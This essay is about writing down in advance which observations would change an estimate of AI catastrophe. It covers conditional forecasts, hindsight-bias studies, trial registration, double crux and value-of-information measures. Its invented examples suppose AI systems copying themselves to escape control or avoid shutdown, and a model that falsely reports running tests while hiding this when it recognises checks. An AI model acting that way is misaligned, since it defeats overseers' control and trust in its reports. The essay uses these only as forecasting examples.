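# Stating in advance which observations would change an estimate of AI catastrophe

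## What it means to commit to an update beforehand

Many people who build artificial intelligence, study it or worry about it estimate the chance that it ends in catastrophe. They usually call this number p(doom), for "probability of doom", and their estimates vary widely. *Not Even Wrong*, by the Cosmos Institute, lists 95 to 100% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, 10 to 20% for the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen, and a mean of about 14% among AI researchers who answered surveys. People also revise their estimates, for example when a new model comes out or a government passes a law. One way to keep these revisions honest is to write down in advance which observations would raise the number, which would lower it, and by how much.

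Take someone who has answered 20% for a year. In the spring a laboratory reports that its researchers can now read some of a model's plans from its internal workings, a parliament passes a law on AI testing, and by June the person notices that the honest answer feels more like 12%. Reasons come easily: the method worked, the law has penalties in it. But the person has also slept badly over this for a year and would dearly like the number to be lower. The news and the wish push the same way, and introspection won't separate them. It would help to know what the same person, asked in January, would have made of a result like this one. Nobody asked in January. (The trap works upward too, for somebody whose friends or employer expect alarm.)

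The risk here is post hoc rationalization, which means finding reasons, after an event, why it fits what one already believed or wished to believe. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* cites Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, since witches pretend to virtue. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Any single trial could seem to rest on evidence, and only someone who had watched many could see that no conduct would have counted towards acquittal.

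### What the number refers to

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe outcome. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes these estimates as best guesses that experts make because there is little empirical evidence. An estimate means little unless the person specifies the outcome and the time frame.

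The outcome matters because one person can consistently give different probabilities to different outcomes, such as 4% to human extinction, 7% to a collapse of civilization that leaves survivors, and 20% to a loss of control in which AI systems run the world and most people live on. News affects these estimates differently. Better vaccines against engineered diseases would lower the first and hardly change the last. The person whose 20% became 12% may not have changed any belief. Perhaps they took the question to mean loss of control in January and something closer to everyone dying in June.

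The date matters as much. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports, from an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, that even some sceptics of AI risk see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Part of the disagreement about danger is therefore about timing. A dated estimate also changes for reasons that have little to do with new arguments. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable Updating About AI Risk*, compares this to a long drive planned for 3 pm that might fall through. The chance of a car accident today rises as 3 pm approaches and nobody cancels, then falls during the drive as fewer miles remain. Someone with no date in mind can't tell that kind of shift from a change of mind.

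The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, specified both the event and the deadline when it asked 22 forecasters and AI specialists who disagreed about the risk to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The median answer at the start was 25% in the group the researchers called "concerned" and 0.10% in the group they called "skeptical", a 250-fold difference. Even so, Lohn describes the groups' figures as estimates of "existential catastrophes" in one place and of extinction in another, and mentions in passing that it is unclear how much destruction counts. Many people also use the first term for futures in which humanity survives in a ruined or powerless state.

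Two experts can give the same probability for the same outcome and date while having very different amounts of evidence. Lohn splits an opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 gives a probability of 25%. So does an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because the probability depends only on the balance between the first two parts. The first expert thinks the evidence is complete, while the second has almost none. The second should presumably expect to change their estimate much more as evidence arrives, but the 25% alone doesn't show this. Asking both experts what they would think after a particular event probably would reveal the difference.

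### Cruxes, tripwires and conditional forecasts

A crux is a claim or event that would change a person's conclusion if it turned out the other way. *Double Crux*, Sabien's chapter in the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques, gives the example of school dress codes. If someone favors dress codes because they reduce distraction and make differences in wealth less noticeable, and good evidence shows that they do neither, that person should drop the view or admit to another reason for it. A useful way to state cruxes is "It would take A, B, or C to make me stop believing X". Two people who disagree can look for a crux they share, called a double crux.

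A crux for p(doom) usually shifts a probability rather than reversing a conclusion. Someone who says "I'd worry more if AI systems started escaping" hasn't specified how much more, what counts as an escape, or how long they will wait for one. A tripwire includes these details. It is an observation that a person writes down beforehand, along with a deadline, a way to tell whether it happened, and the estimate they will adopt in each case.

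The last part of a tripwire is a pair of conditional forecasts. These are the probabilities a person gives the distant outcome (which forecasters call the ultimate question) if some nearer event happens and if it does not. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who says 10% without much thought. The expert then picks a relevant event and estimates how likely it is, and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Combining these three estimates gives 13%. Molly treats this kind of mismatch as information, since it shows that thinking about the event changed the expert's mind.

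Every pair of conditional forecasts implies a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. An event that is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe occurs has a ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate, even if it produces frightening headlines.

### A worked example

Suppose someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% writes the following tripwire (the event and all the numbers are invented). By 31 December 2028, an outside investigator will confirm that an AI system, without being instructed to, kept a copy of itself running outside its developer's control for a week. The person gives this a 30% chance and writes that, if it happens, the estimate of catastrophe will rise to 27%. What should the estimate become if the date passes without a confirmed escape?

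The person has no freedom left there. Imagine 1,000 futures. At 20%, catastrophe strikes in 200 of them. The escape happens in 300, and 27% of those, or 81, end in catastrophe. That leaves 119 catastrophes for the 700 futures without an escape, and 119 out of 700 is 17%. In one line:

0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 17% = 8.1% + 11.9% = 20%

Yudkowsky calls the general rule conservation of expected evidence: the possible later estimates, averaged according to how probable each one is, must equal the present estimate. In symbols, with H for the catastrophe and E for the event:

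P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

The two moves differ in size because they differ in probability. A 30% chance of a 7-point rise balances a 70% chance of a 3-point fall, since 0.3 × 7 and 0.7 × 3 both equal 2.1.

People more naturally commit to "27% if it happens, no change if it doesn't." But 0.3 × 27% + 0.7 × 20% is 22.1%, so someone who says this does not believe 20% today. Raising today's estimate to 22.1% doesn't fix the commitment, because ending at 20% after a 2028 without an escape would then be a fall. "No change if it doesn't" is true only if today's estimate is already 27%, and then an escape wouldn't change it either. The mistake is easy to make, probably because a deadline that passes quietly doesn't feel like an event. But if an escape would be evidence of danger, the lack of one must be evidence of safety, though weaker.

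The same 1,000 futures give the likelihood ratio. Of the 200 that end in catastrophe, 81 (40.5%) contain the escape. Of the 800 that don't, 219 (27.4%) contain it. The ratio of these percentages is 1.48, or about 1.5. (Odds give the same answer faster, since moving from 20% to 27% raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.37, which is about 1.5 times as high.) So the person has claimed that an escape is about one and a half times as probable in a future that ends in catastrophe as in one that doesn't. A colleague could object that escapes may be nearly as common in the futures without catastrophe, because developers there will catch them and fix the vulnerability.

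The rule also limits how far an expected event can move an estimate. If the person had given the escape a 90% chance, they could not consistently raise their estimate to 27% after seeing it, because 27% of 900 futures is 243 catastrophes and only 200 futures end in catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the general limit, which is that people should assign at most a one-in-x chance to their estimate later multiplying by x. Someone at 1% should therefore assign at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%.

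Carlsmith thinks many people break this rule when estimating AI risk, and that he did too. In his 2023 example, when GPT-6 was still a distant prospect, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their estimate today should be 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%). Yet the same person, asked casually, may say 10%, and rise to 42% or more only after encountering GPT-6, even though it is as smart as they predicted. Carlsmith himself had published a 5% estimate of doom by 2070, alongside a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that, if such systems existed, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding doom. He decided that he would be far more frightened than that, and that 5% had been too low.

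The estimate a person commits to in advance should be the one the evidence would justify, which can differ from the fear they expect to feel. A person with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump when they board, and Carlsmith agrees that they should not raise it beforehand.

A person can still expect their estimate to move in a particular direction. In the worked example, the person should think it 70% likely that the estimate will fall, but the fall has to be small. Size also matters for the person who drifted from 20% to 12%, because a drop that large requires evidence about 1.8 times as probable in worlds that avoid catastrophe as in worlds that don't. That person can still ask whether the laboratory's result was strong enough, but will now judge it knowing which answer would be a relief.

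The arithmetic checks only that the estimates are consistent. For the same 30% event, someone whose current estimate is 20% could write 21% if it happens and 19.6% if it doesn't, or 60% and 2.9%. Both pairs average to about 20% when weighted by the event's probability. Writing a number down also doesn't oblige anyone to defend it once it looks foolish. Carlsmith advises people whose old estimate was badly off to say "oops".

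People disagree about how useful this practice is for estimates of AI catastrophe. Advocates value it as a guard against self-deception, since a written number is harder to distort than a memory. Forecasting researchers add that people can search systematically for observations worth committing to and measure how far each would move an estimate. Critics doubt that such estimates can be tested. Cosmos Institute argues that no outcome could show a 30% estimate wrong, because the estimate allows for both a good ending and a bad one. Others say that the case for doom makes no prediction that could fail before the catastrophe itself. Defenders of that case reply that it does make predictions, but that these mostly count against particular rival views and that the decisive evidence comes late.

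## The case for naming the observation first

The person whose estimate drifted from 20% to 12% could still try, in June, to work out how much the laboratory's result would have changed their estimate in January. If it would have lowered the estimate by eight points, the evidence justifies the drift. The case for writing the answer down in January rests largely on findings that people who already know the outcome are bad at judging what they would have thought beforehand, even when they try.

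### What people think they expected

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that the British in India began in 1814 against the Gurkhas of Nepal. The facts pointed both ways, since the Gurkhas had only some 12,000 men but fought bravely in mountains that suited their raids. Fischhoff listed four possible endings (a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement) and asked how probable each had been, given the passage. One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra final sentence that reported a different ending to each group as fact, so most of these students read a false ending.

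English-speaking students who read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among students who read no ending and 38.4% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. In all 24 comparisons, people who had read an ending gave it a higher probability than people who hadn't, by an average of 10.8 points. Hearing that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, and the effect was larger for endings that had seemed unlikely.

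The endings also changed which facts seemed to matter. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one run, students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

Part of this could be ordinary learning, since a person who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas. To allow for that, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the passages with endings attached and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known what happened, which is the question the person in June has to answer. In 13 of 16 cases, the students still gave the reported ending a higher probability than people who hadn't known it. The average difference was 9.2 points, not significantly less than the 10.8 points for students who had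 no such instruction. In a third experiment, 94 students had to guess what other students who didn't know the ending had answered. They similarly overestimated the probability those students gave the reported ending, by 8.7 points. People who look back at somebody else's old forecast and call it obviously foolish are probably making this mistake too.

A further study, by Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth, comes closest to the case of a remembered risk estimate, because it used people's own predictions. On the eve of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, participants gave probabilities for events such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they tried to recall those probabilities. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they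 believed had not. Many events they had called very unlikely did happen, but they remembered hardly any of these surprises. This matters because surprises are the main sign that one's picture of the world needs correcting.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication of the 1975 results and two failures. With 890 participants, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending, and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small one (0.12) when they pooled all the comparisons. In the other failure, Pinto (2024) also looked at depressive symptoms and described the result in almost the same words as Seda and colleagues, so the two studies may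 share participants. The effect in this task may therefore be much smaller than Fischhoff thought. But these replications tested what people think they would have guessed about an unfamiliar war, which is only indirect evidence about what people remember having predicted.

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. A dated note written in January lets someone read in June what they thought at the time, instead of reconstructing it from memory.

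### Fixing the test before seeing the result

Medical researchers faced a related problem. A heart trial can measure many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks, strokes and blood pressure. If a drug does nothing and the trial tracks ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of showing a benefit by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. An investigator who sees the data before choosing the main outcome can then report a success in good faith. To prevent this, investigators enter the main outcome in a public registry, such as the American site ClinicalTrials.gov, before the results come in.

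Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, tracked success rates over the period when registration became a requirement. They looked at large trials supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute between 1970 and 2012. Each trial cost more than $500,000 a year and tested a drug or dietary supplement against cardiovascular disease in adults. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. If the true success rate had stayed the same, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in 2,000 times.

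Kaplan and Irvin also checked some other changes around 2000 that might explain the decline. Later trials might have compared new drugs with existing ones instead of a placebo, which makes a benefit harder to show, or industry might have sponsored fewer of them. Neither explained the decline well, and registration had the strongest association with null results. Journals' preference for positive results didn't account for it either. The BMJ (2015) reported that investigators had published 88% of the trials, with a slight delay for the null ones. Still, this is a comparison of two periods, and trials weren't randomly assigned to register. Ordinary care for heart patients presumably also improved over these decades, which would leave a new drug less room to show a benefit. Registration probably explains some of the fall from 57% to 8%, but it is hard to say how much.

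Some journals publish "registered reports", which reviewers accept on the basis of the question and method, before any data are collected. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers in psychology from the same period. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

It is not credible that psychologists guess right 96% of the time. But the gap between ordinary and registered studies has several causes. Ordinary journals reject null results or never receive them, authors adjust their analyses or hypotheses after seeing the data, and researchers may choose the registered format for ideas they already doubt. Only the adjusting is clearly self-deception, and the study can't separate its effect from those of the other causes.

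### What carries over to a private estimate

A person who follows AI news is somewhat like the investigator with ten outcomes. Suppose that 20 developments come along in a year. Each is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, and ten point towards catastrophe and ten away from it. They cancel, so somebody who began the year at 20% should end it at 20%. Now suppose that this person, without meaning to cheat, finds a plausible reason to dismiss each of the ten bad ones, such as that the test was artificial, the company has already fixed the problem, or the journalist misunderstood. The ten good ones shrink the odds by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and the estimate falls to just under 9%, which is a larger drop than the one from 20% to 12%.

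Deciding in January which developments will count, and for how much, makes it harder to decide this after seeing what happened. Registration guards against choosing a test after seeing the results for the same reason. The remembered-predictions study also applies, since last year's p(doom) is the sort of number that people misremember.

A short list of observations can't cover everything, and it would be silly to ignore an important event because nobody listed it. Clinical researchers may analyze data in ways they did not plan, so long as they report which analyses were planned and which were not. Someone keeping an estimate of AI catastrophe could do the same. When a listed event occurs, they would move the estimate by the amount they wrote down, and they would log any other change separately with its reason. After a few years the log would show how much of the change came from listed events,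 and whether the rest always went in the direction they were hoping for.

The evidence from trials doesn't show that people who commit in advance end up with better estimates of AI catastrophe. Registered trials are more trustworthy partly because other trials and, eventually, patients' health can confirm them. An estimate for 2100 can't be checked that way within most people's lifetimes. Fischhoff had the same difficulty with his historical questions. He asks who could prove someone wrong for claiming that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7%, or 98.6%. Only an estimate of 100% would certainly be mistaken, because no such war happened. A tripwire also commits a person to a judgment made with less information than they will have later. Someone can honestly and carefully write in January that an escaped AI system should move their estimate by seven points, and still be wrong. Sticking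 to the note would then preserve the error, though the note does leave a record in which the error is visible.

### Writing it down where others can see

There is good evidence against assuming that a public note helps more than a private one, even though other people will notice if the author ignores it. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people expected to justify their judgments to others. The effect depended a great deal on timing. People thought more carefully and self-critically when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience whose views they didn't know, and who cared about accuracy and about how they had reached the judgment. When they learned this only after committing themselves, they tended to put their effort into defending what they had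 already said. When they knew the audience's views, they tended to shift towards them.

Posting "my p(doom) is 20%" online meets both of the bad conditions, because the number becomes a public position and the author often knows the readers' opinions well. Lowering it to 12% would draw disapproval on a forum where most members expect catastrophe, and so would raising it to 27% among investors in AI companies.

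Publishing a tripwire might work better than publishing only a number, because it commits the author in advance to changing the estimate. Someone who has written "20% now, 27% if an AI system escapes by the end of 2028" can stay consistent after an escape only by raising the estimate to 27%. This is a guess, though, since Lerner and Tetlock were reviewing studies of ordinary judgments and choices. The author could also become defensive about whether the escape really counted, and Tetlock has catalogued the excuses that experts give when their forecasts fail.

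The review suggests that forecasters work out the events and numbers first, knowing that well-informed readers with mixed views will see their reasoning, and publish afterwards. Another person should then judge whether an event has happened, preferably someone who doesn't favor either answer. People who don't trust themselves in front of an audience can email the note to a friend instead. This removes some of the outside pressure but preserves the date and wording, which is most of what the hindsight experiments support.

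### Double crux

A person still has to work out which events to write down. People find it hard to see what their own conclusion depends on, and somebody who disagrees can often help. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches a technique called double crux for getting that help.

CFAR's original write-up, also by Sabien, lists four prerequisites. Participants must be able to think they might be the one who is wrong. They must assume good faith, meaning that whatever led the other person to their belief would have led most people to it. They must think that a well-defined question has a true answer, even if nobody can find it. And they must be curious about the question, or at least about how the other person sees it.

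Then they look for a double crux. If one person believes A and the other believes A is false, a double crux is a second statement, B, that they also disagree about, such that the believer would give up A if B turned out to be false and the doubter would accept A if B turned out to be true. In the write-up's example, A is that middle school students should wear uniforms, and B is that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge each other by their clothes. Ideally, B is closer than A to something a person could check. The conversation can succeed without settling B, as long as both people now accept "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", because their clash of opinions has then become a disagreement about the facts.

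The procedure has five steps:

1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference of confidence, such as 60% against 90%, and doesn't have to be yes against no.
2. Make it concrete, by defining terms and choosing specific cases. Arguing over whether Steve should have said hello by the elevator yesterday gets further than arguing over whether Steve should be more sociable.
3. Look for a shared crux. Each person first searches for their own, because hearing the other's list first would bias the search, and then they compare.
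4. Check that it resonates. Each person imagines that B has been settled against them and notices whether they would really change their mind, or whether some unspoken reservation remains.
5. Repeat with B in place of A, until they reach something they can research or test.

CFAR recommends doing this on paper or a whiteboard so that everyone works from the same wording. It also tells people who can't say why they believe something to try predicting instead. Someone who favors school uniforms, for example, might describe in detail the better world they would bring, which can reveal reasons that the question "why?" does not. Predicting suits estimates of AI risk, which are already predictions.

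In what CFAR calls the strong version, both people know the method and have agreed to use it. The weak version is harder because only one person knows the method. Somebody who is already annoyed can take a proposal to discuss the underlying reasons for everyone's beliefs as a trap. The person who knows the method is supposed to approach with the question "What do you see that I don't?" and to go first in saying what would change their own mind. CFAR warns that people can tell when the curiosity is fake.

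### An invented conversation

Ines puts the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 25%, and Colin puts it at 1%. Ines says that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend, is hard. Colin answers that engineers solve hard problems all the time. Neither has said what event, by what date, would count against their view, so they could argue like this indefinitely.

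Both have learned double crux, so they spend ten minutes writing lists separately. Ines writes that companies will release systems they don't understand, that training teaches a system to hide bad behavior instead of dropping it, and that nobody will be able to switch off a system the whole economy uses. Colin writes that governments will step in after the first serious accident, and that training works, because each model he has used lies to him less than the last. When they compare lists, they find that their entries on training contradict each other.

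Colin says he would be much more worried if training only hid the faults, because his 1% estimate depends heavily on training removing them. Ines says she would worry less if training really removed them, though she would still be concerned about the companies. So the crux matters more to Colin than to her. CFAR advises people with several partial cruxes to say so and carry on, which they do.

"Training hides faults" is still too vague to check. Colin suggests a case that he has seen himself, in which an AI system says that it ran a test on some software when it hadn't. A developer can train a system until this kind of lying disappears from the developer's own checks. If the training removed the fault, the lying should also stay rare in checks that the developer never saw. If the system only learned what the developer was looking for, it should come back. They write:

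"By 31 December 2028, an independent group will publish test results showing that the most capable model then on sale still lies about its work at least half as often as it did before its developer trained it not to."

Ines thinks this has a 60% chance, assuming that somebody runs the test, and Colin thinks 5%. If nobody runs it, neither will move.

Ines and Colin then check whether the observation they named feels right. Ines imagines a 2028 report which finds that the lying has not returned. She is relieved, but then suspects that a system good at hiding things might have recognized the tests. Had she kept this doubt to herself, she could have used it to dismiss the report when it came out, so they add that the testers must mix their checks into ordinary paid work. Colin imagines the opposite report and wants to blame sloppy testers, so they add that a second group must get the same result.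 Each of them adjusts their probabilities for the new wording, ends up roughly where they started, and writes down what they will think after the report.

| | Chance that the lying returns | Estimate now | If it returns | If it stays away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | 25% | 32% | 14.5% |
| Colin | 5% | 1% | 11% | 0.5% |

Both rows average to the current estimates. For Ines, 0.6 × 32% + 0.4 × 14.5% is 25%, and for Colin, 0.05 × 11% + 0.95 × 0.5% is about 1%. The gap between them is 24 points now, and would be 21 if the lying returns and 14 if it doesn't. This isn't a double crux by CFAR's strict definition, because neither would adopt the other's conclusion. When estimates are this far apart, a shared event that moves both people in the same direction is about as much as one can reasonably expect.

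Colin's figures also imply that the lying returns in 55% of the futures that end in extinction and in only 4.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 12. For Ines the figures are 77% and 54%, a ratio of about 1.4. By her estimate, then, in more than half of the futures where humanity survives, training has failed to remove the fault and something else has saved everyone. Colin asks what that would be, and Ines says that some company would notice the lying and hold its model back. Her answer takes them back to the item on her list about companies releasing systems they don't understand, which is where the next round should start. If they had compared only their two headline numbers, they would have gone on thinking that they disagreed about engineering.

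### Does the crux do the work?

In the comments under Sabien's original post, one reader suggests that the crux itself may contribute little, and that the method might help simply because it gives people something to do other than win. The same reader has had good results with a much simpler rule, saying what is right in the other person's argument before criticizing any of it, and reports that this can work even if only one person follows it. Another commenter replies that the crux does a lot, because it forces the conversation onto something more specific than the main topic and makes it harder for a person who loses a point to say that it wasn't the main thing. In a further reply, a commenter agrees with both and credits a significant part of the value to the change of attitude.

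The skeptical reader may well be right about a conversation that ends the same evening, and nothing in the comments settles the question. But a tripwire is tested years later. By 2028 the friendly mood between Ines and Colin will be gone, while the sentence about independent testers will still be on paper. The reply about goalposts therefore matters more for tripwires.

Another commenter objects that the uniforms example breaks CFAR's own rule about objective truth, because whether students "should" wear uniforms depends on what one wants for them, which facts alone can't settle. A reply in the thread says that people do talk this way, and that a good partner helps them turn "should" into a claim about effects. The objection doesn't apply to extinction by 2100, which is a question of fact, but it does apply to a "comparably severe outcome". Two people might agree on every event of the century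 and still disagree over whether a comfortable humanity that no longer makes its own decisions has suffered a catastrophe.

Readers who tried the method reported mixed results. A group in Chicago worked in pairs at blackboards for about 15 minutes and had trouble finding real disagreements. One participant accepted every factual point he thought his disagreement depended on and still doubted the conclusion, which suggests that he had not found his real crux. Another changed his mind and then couldn't reconstruct the argument that had changed it. The reporter suggested writing down the key points during the discussion, which fits well with Fischhoff's findings about memory. Another group spent most of an hour defining "objective moral truth". *Training regime day 9 double crux*, an online lesson based on CFAR's course, repeats the instructors' claim that they have always found a double crux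 when they looked for one, though it sometimes took more than five hours. That claim comes from people who teach the method, and finding a shared crux is much easier than resolving a disagreement.

A controlled trial would be simple enough to design. Researchers could give some pairs the whole procedure, tell others only to stop trying to win, and give the rest no instructions, then compare how far their estimates moved and how accurate their predictions were. Sabien's handbook chapter describes double crux as preliminary and says it "has yet to receive formal study", so the case for it rests on users' reports and the plausibility of its steps.

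Dan, a commenter from CFAR, gave six examples of disagreements that suit the method, such as two founders who differ over whether their startup should put most of its effort into improving the product. In these cases the people will act on the answer, neither has worked out their own reasoning in detail, and each is among the other's best sources of information. Arguments about AI catastrophe usually meet the second condition and often the first, but they meet the third much less well. A founder can learn from a co-founder who has talked to customers, whereas neither Ines nor Colin has much evidence about the year 2100 that the other lacks.

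A reader of the handbook chapter described an argument he had with several practitioners of double crux, over a question he compares to judging whether a surgeon is cutting correctly when nobody in the discussion knows any medicine. They looked for a testable crux among their existing beliefs, without studying the subject, and didn't find one. Two friends who disagree about AI can fail in the same way. They would do better to take their candidate events to people who know the technical work or have a record of good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute did this on a larger scale when it set its concerned and skeptical groups to look for cruxes.

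## Measuring which observations would move people

Ines and Colin found an event that would change both their estimates, but they couldn't tell whether another event, which neither had thought of, would have changed them more. Forecasting researchers want to measure cruxes partly because people choose them badly by intuition. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts on AI risk to name events that would raise their estimates a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The experts tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than likelier, duller ones, though the interviewers suspect that their own technique encouraged this.

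### Value of information

The researchers mainly use value of information (VOI), which measures how much a person expects the answer to a nearer-term question to change their forecast of the ultimate question. VOI builds on the log score, a rule that penalizes forecasters more the less probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave an outcome 50% loses 1 bit when it happens, one who gave it 25% loses 2 bits, and one who gave it 100% loses nothing.

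Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 25% will lose 2 bits if it happens and about 0.415 bits if it doesn't, so they expect to lose an average of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.415, or 0.811 bits. This average is called entropy, and it measures how uncertain they are. Learning the answer would reduce it to zero, so no piece of information can be worth more than 0.811 bits to them.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe such a person considering a crux. The person gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, their estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The uncertainty left over is 0.335 bits in the first case and 0.878 bits in the second:

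Average left over: 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits

VOI: 0.811 − 0.769 = 0.042 bits

Share of the maximum: 0.042 ÷ 0.811 = 5.2%

The last figure is the percentage of maximum value of information, or POM VOI. In general, with U for the ultimate question and C for the crux:

POM VOI = 1 − [P(C) × entropy(P(U|C)) + P(not C) × entropy(P(U|not C))] ÷ entropy(P(U))

entropy(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

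If the event doesn't happen, which is more likely, the person ends up less sure than before, because 29.7% is closer to 50% than 25% is. Such an answer can still be worth having, since on average over both possible answers, learning the answer never adds uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues define VOI slightly differently, as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the later estimates and the present one, but the two calculations give the same number.

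When people start far apart, the share of their uncertainty that a crux would resolve matters more than the number of bits. Rosenberg and colleagues pair their first example with a skeptic at 1%, who also gives a crux a 20% chance and would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't. The skeptic has only 0.081 bits of uncertainty, and the crux would resolve 0.0075 of them on average. That is less than a fifth of the bits it would resolve for the concerned person, but it is 9.3% of the skeptic's uncertainty. The invented figures for Ines and Colin give shares of 3.7% for her and 17% for him, which fits their sense that the crux mattered more to him.

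### Cruxes and red flags

Because VOI multiplies the size of a change by its probability, it can rank an unlikely event very low even if that event would greatly change someone's estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a 35% chance that AI systems will copy themselves and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. This question has a POM VOI of about 2.1%, similar to the highest-ranked questions in their study. If Alice also gave a one-in-1,000 chance to an event that would raise her estimate to 90%, that event's POM VOI would be only 0.2%.

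The researchers call this second type of event a red flag, which would raise an estimate a lot if it happened, even if it is unlikely. A green flag would similarly lower the estimate. For the skeptical group, one red flag was a pair of AI disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths. The median skeptic gave this a 0.25% chance and would have raised their estimate from about 0.10% to 1.30% if it happened, but its median POM VOI was 0.01%. An event can also be quite likely but worthless as evidence. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a package of the study's data and code, a participant called Eve puts catastrophe at 3% and gives a 15% chance to a cyberattack that kills or injures at least a hundred people. Eve's estimate would still be 3% after such an attack, so the VOI is zero.

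There is still reason to include red flags among the tripwires. People have the most to explain away after a red flag, so it helps to have written down the new estimate beforehand. But if a list contains only red flags, then nearly always, none of them will happen, and that should hardly change the estimate. If Alice's one-in-1,000 event doesn't happen, her estimate falls from 20% to 19.9%. Anyone who wants to learn something by 2030 needs events that have a real chance of happening and a real chance of not happening.

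### Value of discrimination

A crux that is informative for one person may not reduce a disagreement between two. Value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much two people's estimates are expected to converge once they learn whether some earlier event happened. The researchers measure the present disagreement by adding up how much each person would gain, in log score, by switching to the other's estimate if the other were right. They repeat the calculation with the estimates the two people would hold if the event happened and those they would hold if it didn't, then average the two results, weighted by the event's probability. Since the two people may disagree about that probability, the researchers use the geometric mean of their odds. VOD is the present disagreement minus this average, and it is negative if learning the outcome is expected to push them apart.

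Suppose Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would raise their estimates to 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030. If it didn't, Alice would drop to about 0.1% and Bob to about 0.7%. They disagree about the danger almost entirely because Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Waiting until 2030 would remove 99.3% of their disagreement.

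Ines and Colin would gain less from their 2028 test, but still a great deal. If we take about 22% as the compromise between her 60% and his 5%, their expected gap falls from 24 points to about 15.5. Real pairs closed much less of their gap.

### Asking experts for better questions

McCaslin and colleagues wanted to know whether careful interviews would produce more informative questions than those forecasters already argue about online. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting competitions. Each interview lasted about an hour and usually began with the interviewee's estimate of the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The interviewee then brainstormed events that might happen by 2030, chose the best, and said what their estimate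 would be if it happened. They usually repeated this for 2050 and 2070, assuming the earlier events had happened. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events in which each branch ends in a different estimate of that chance. On average, the events that interviewees chose would have multiplied their estimates by about 1.9.

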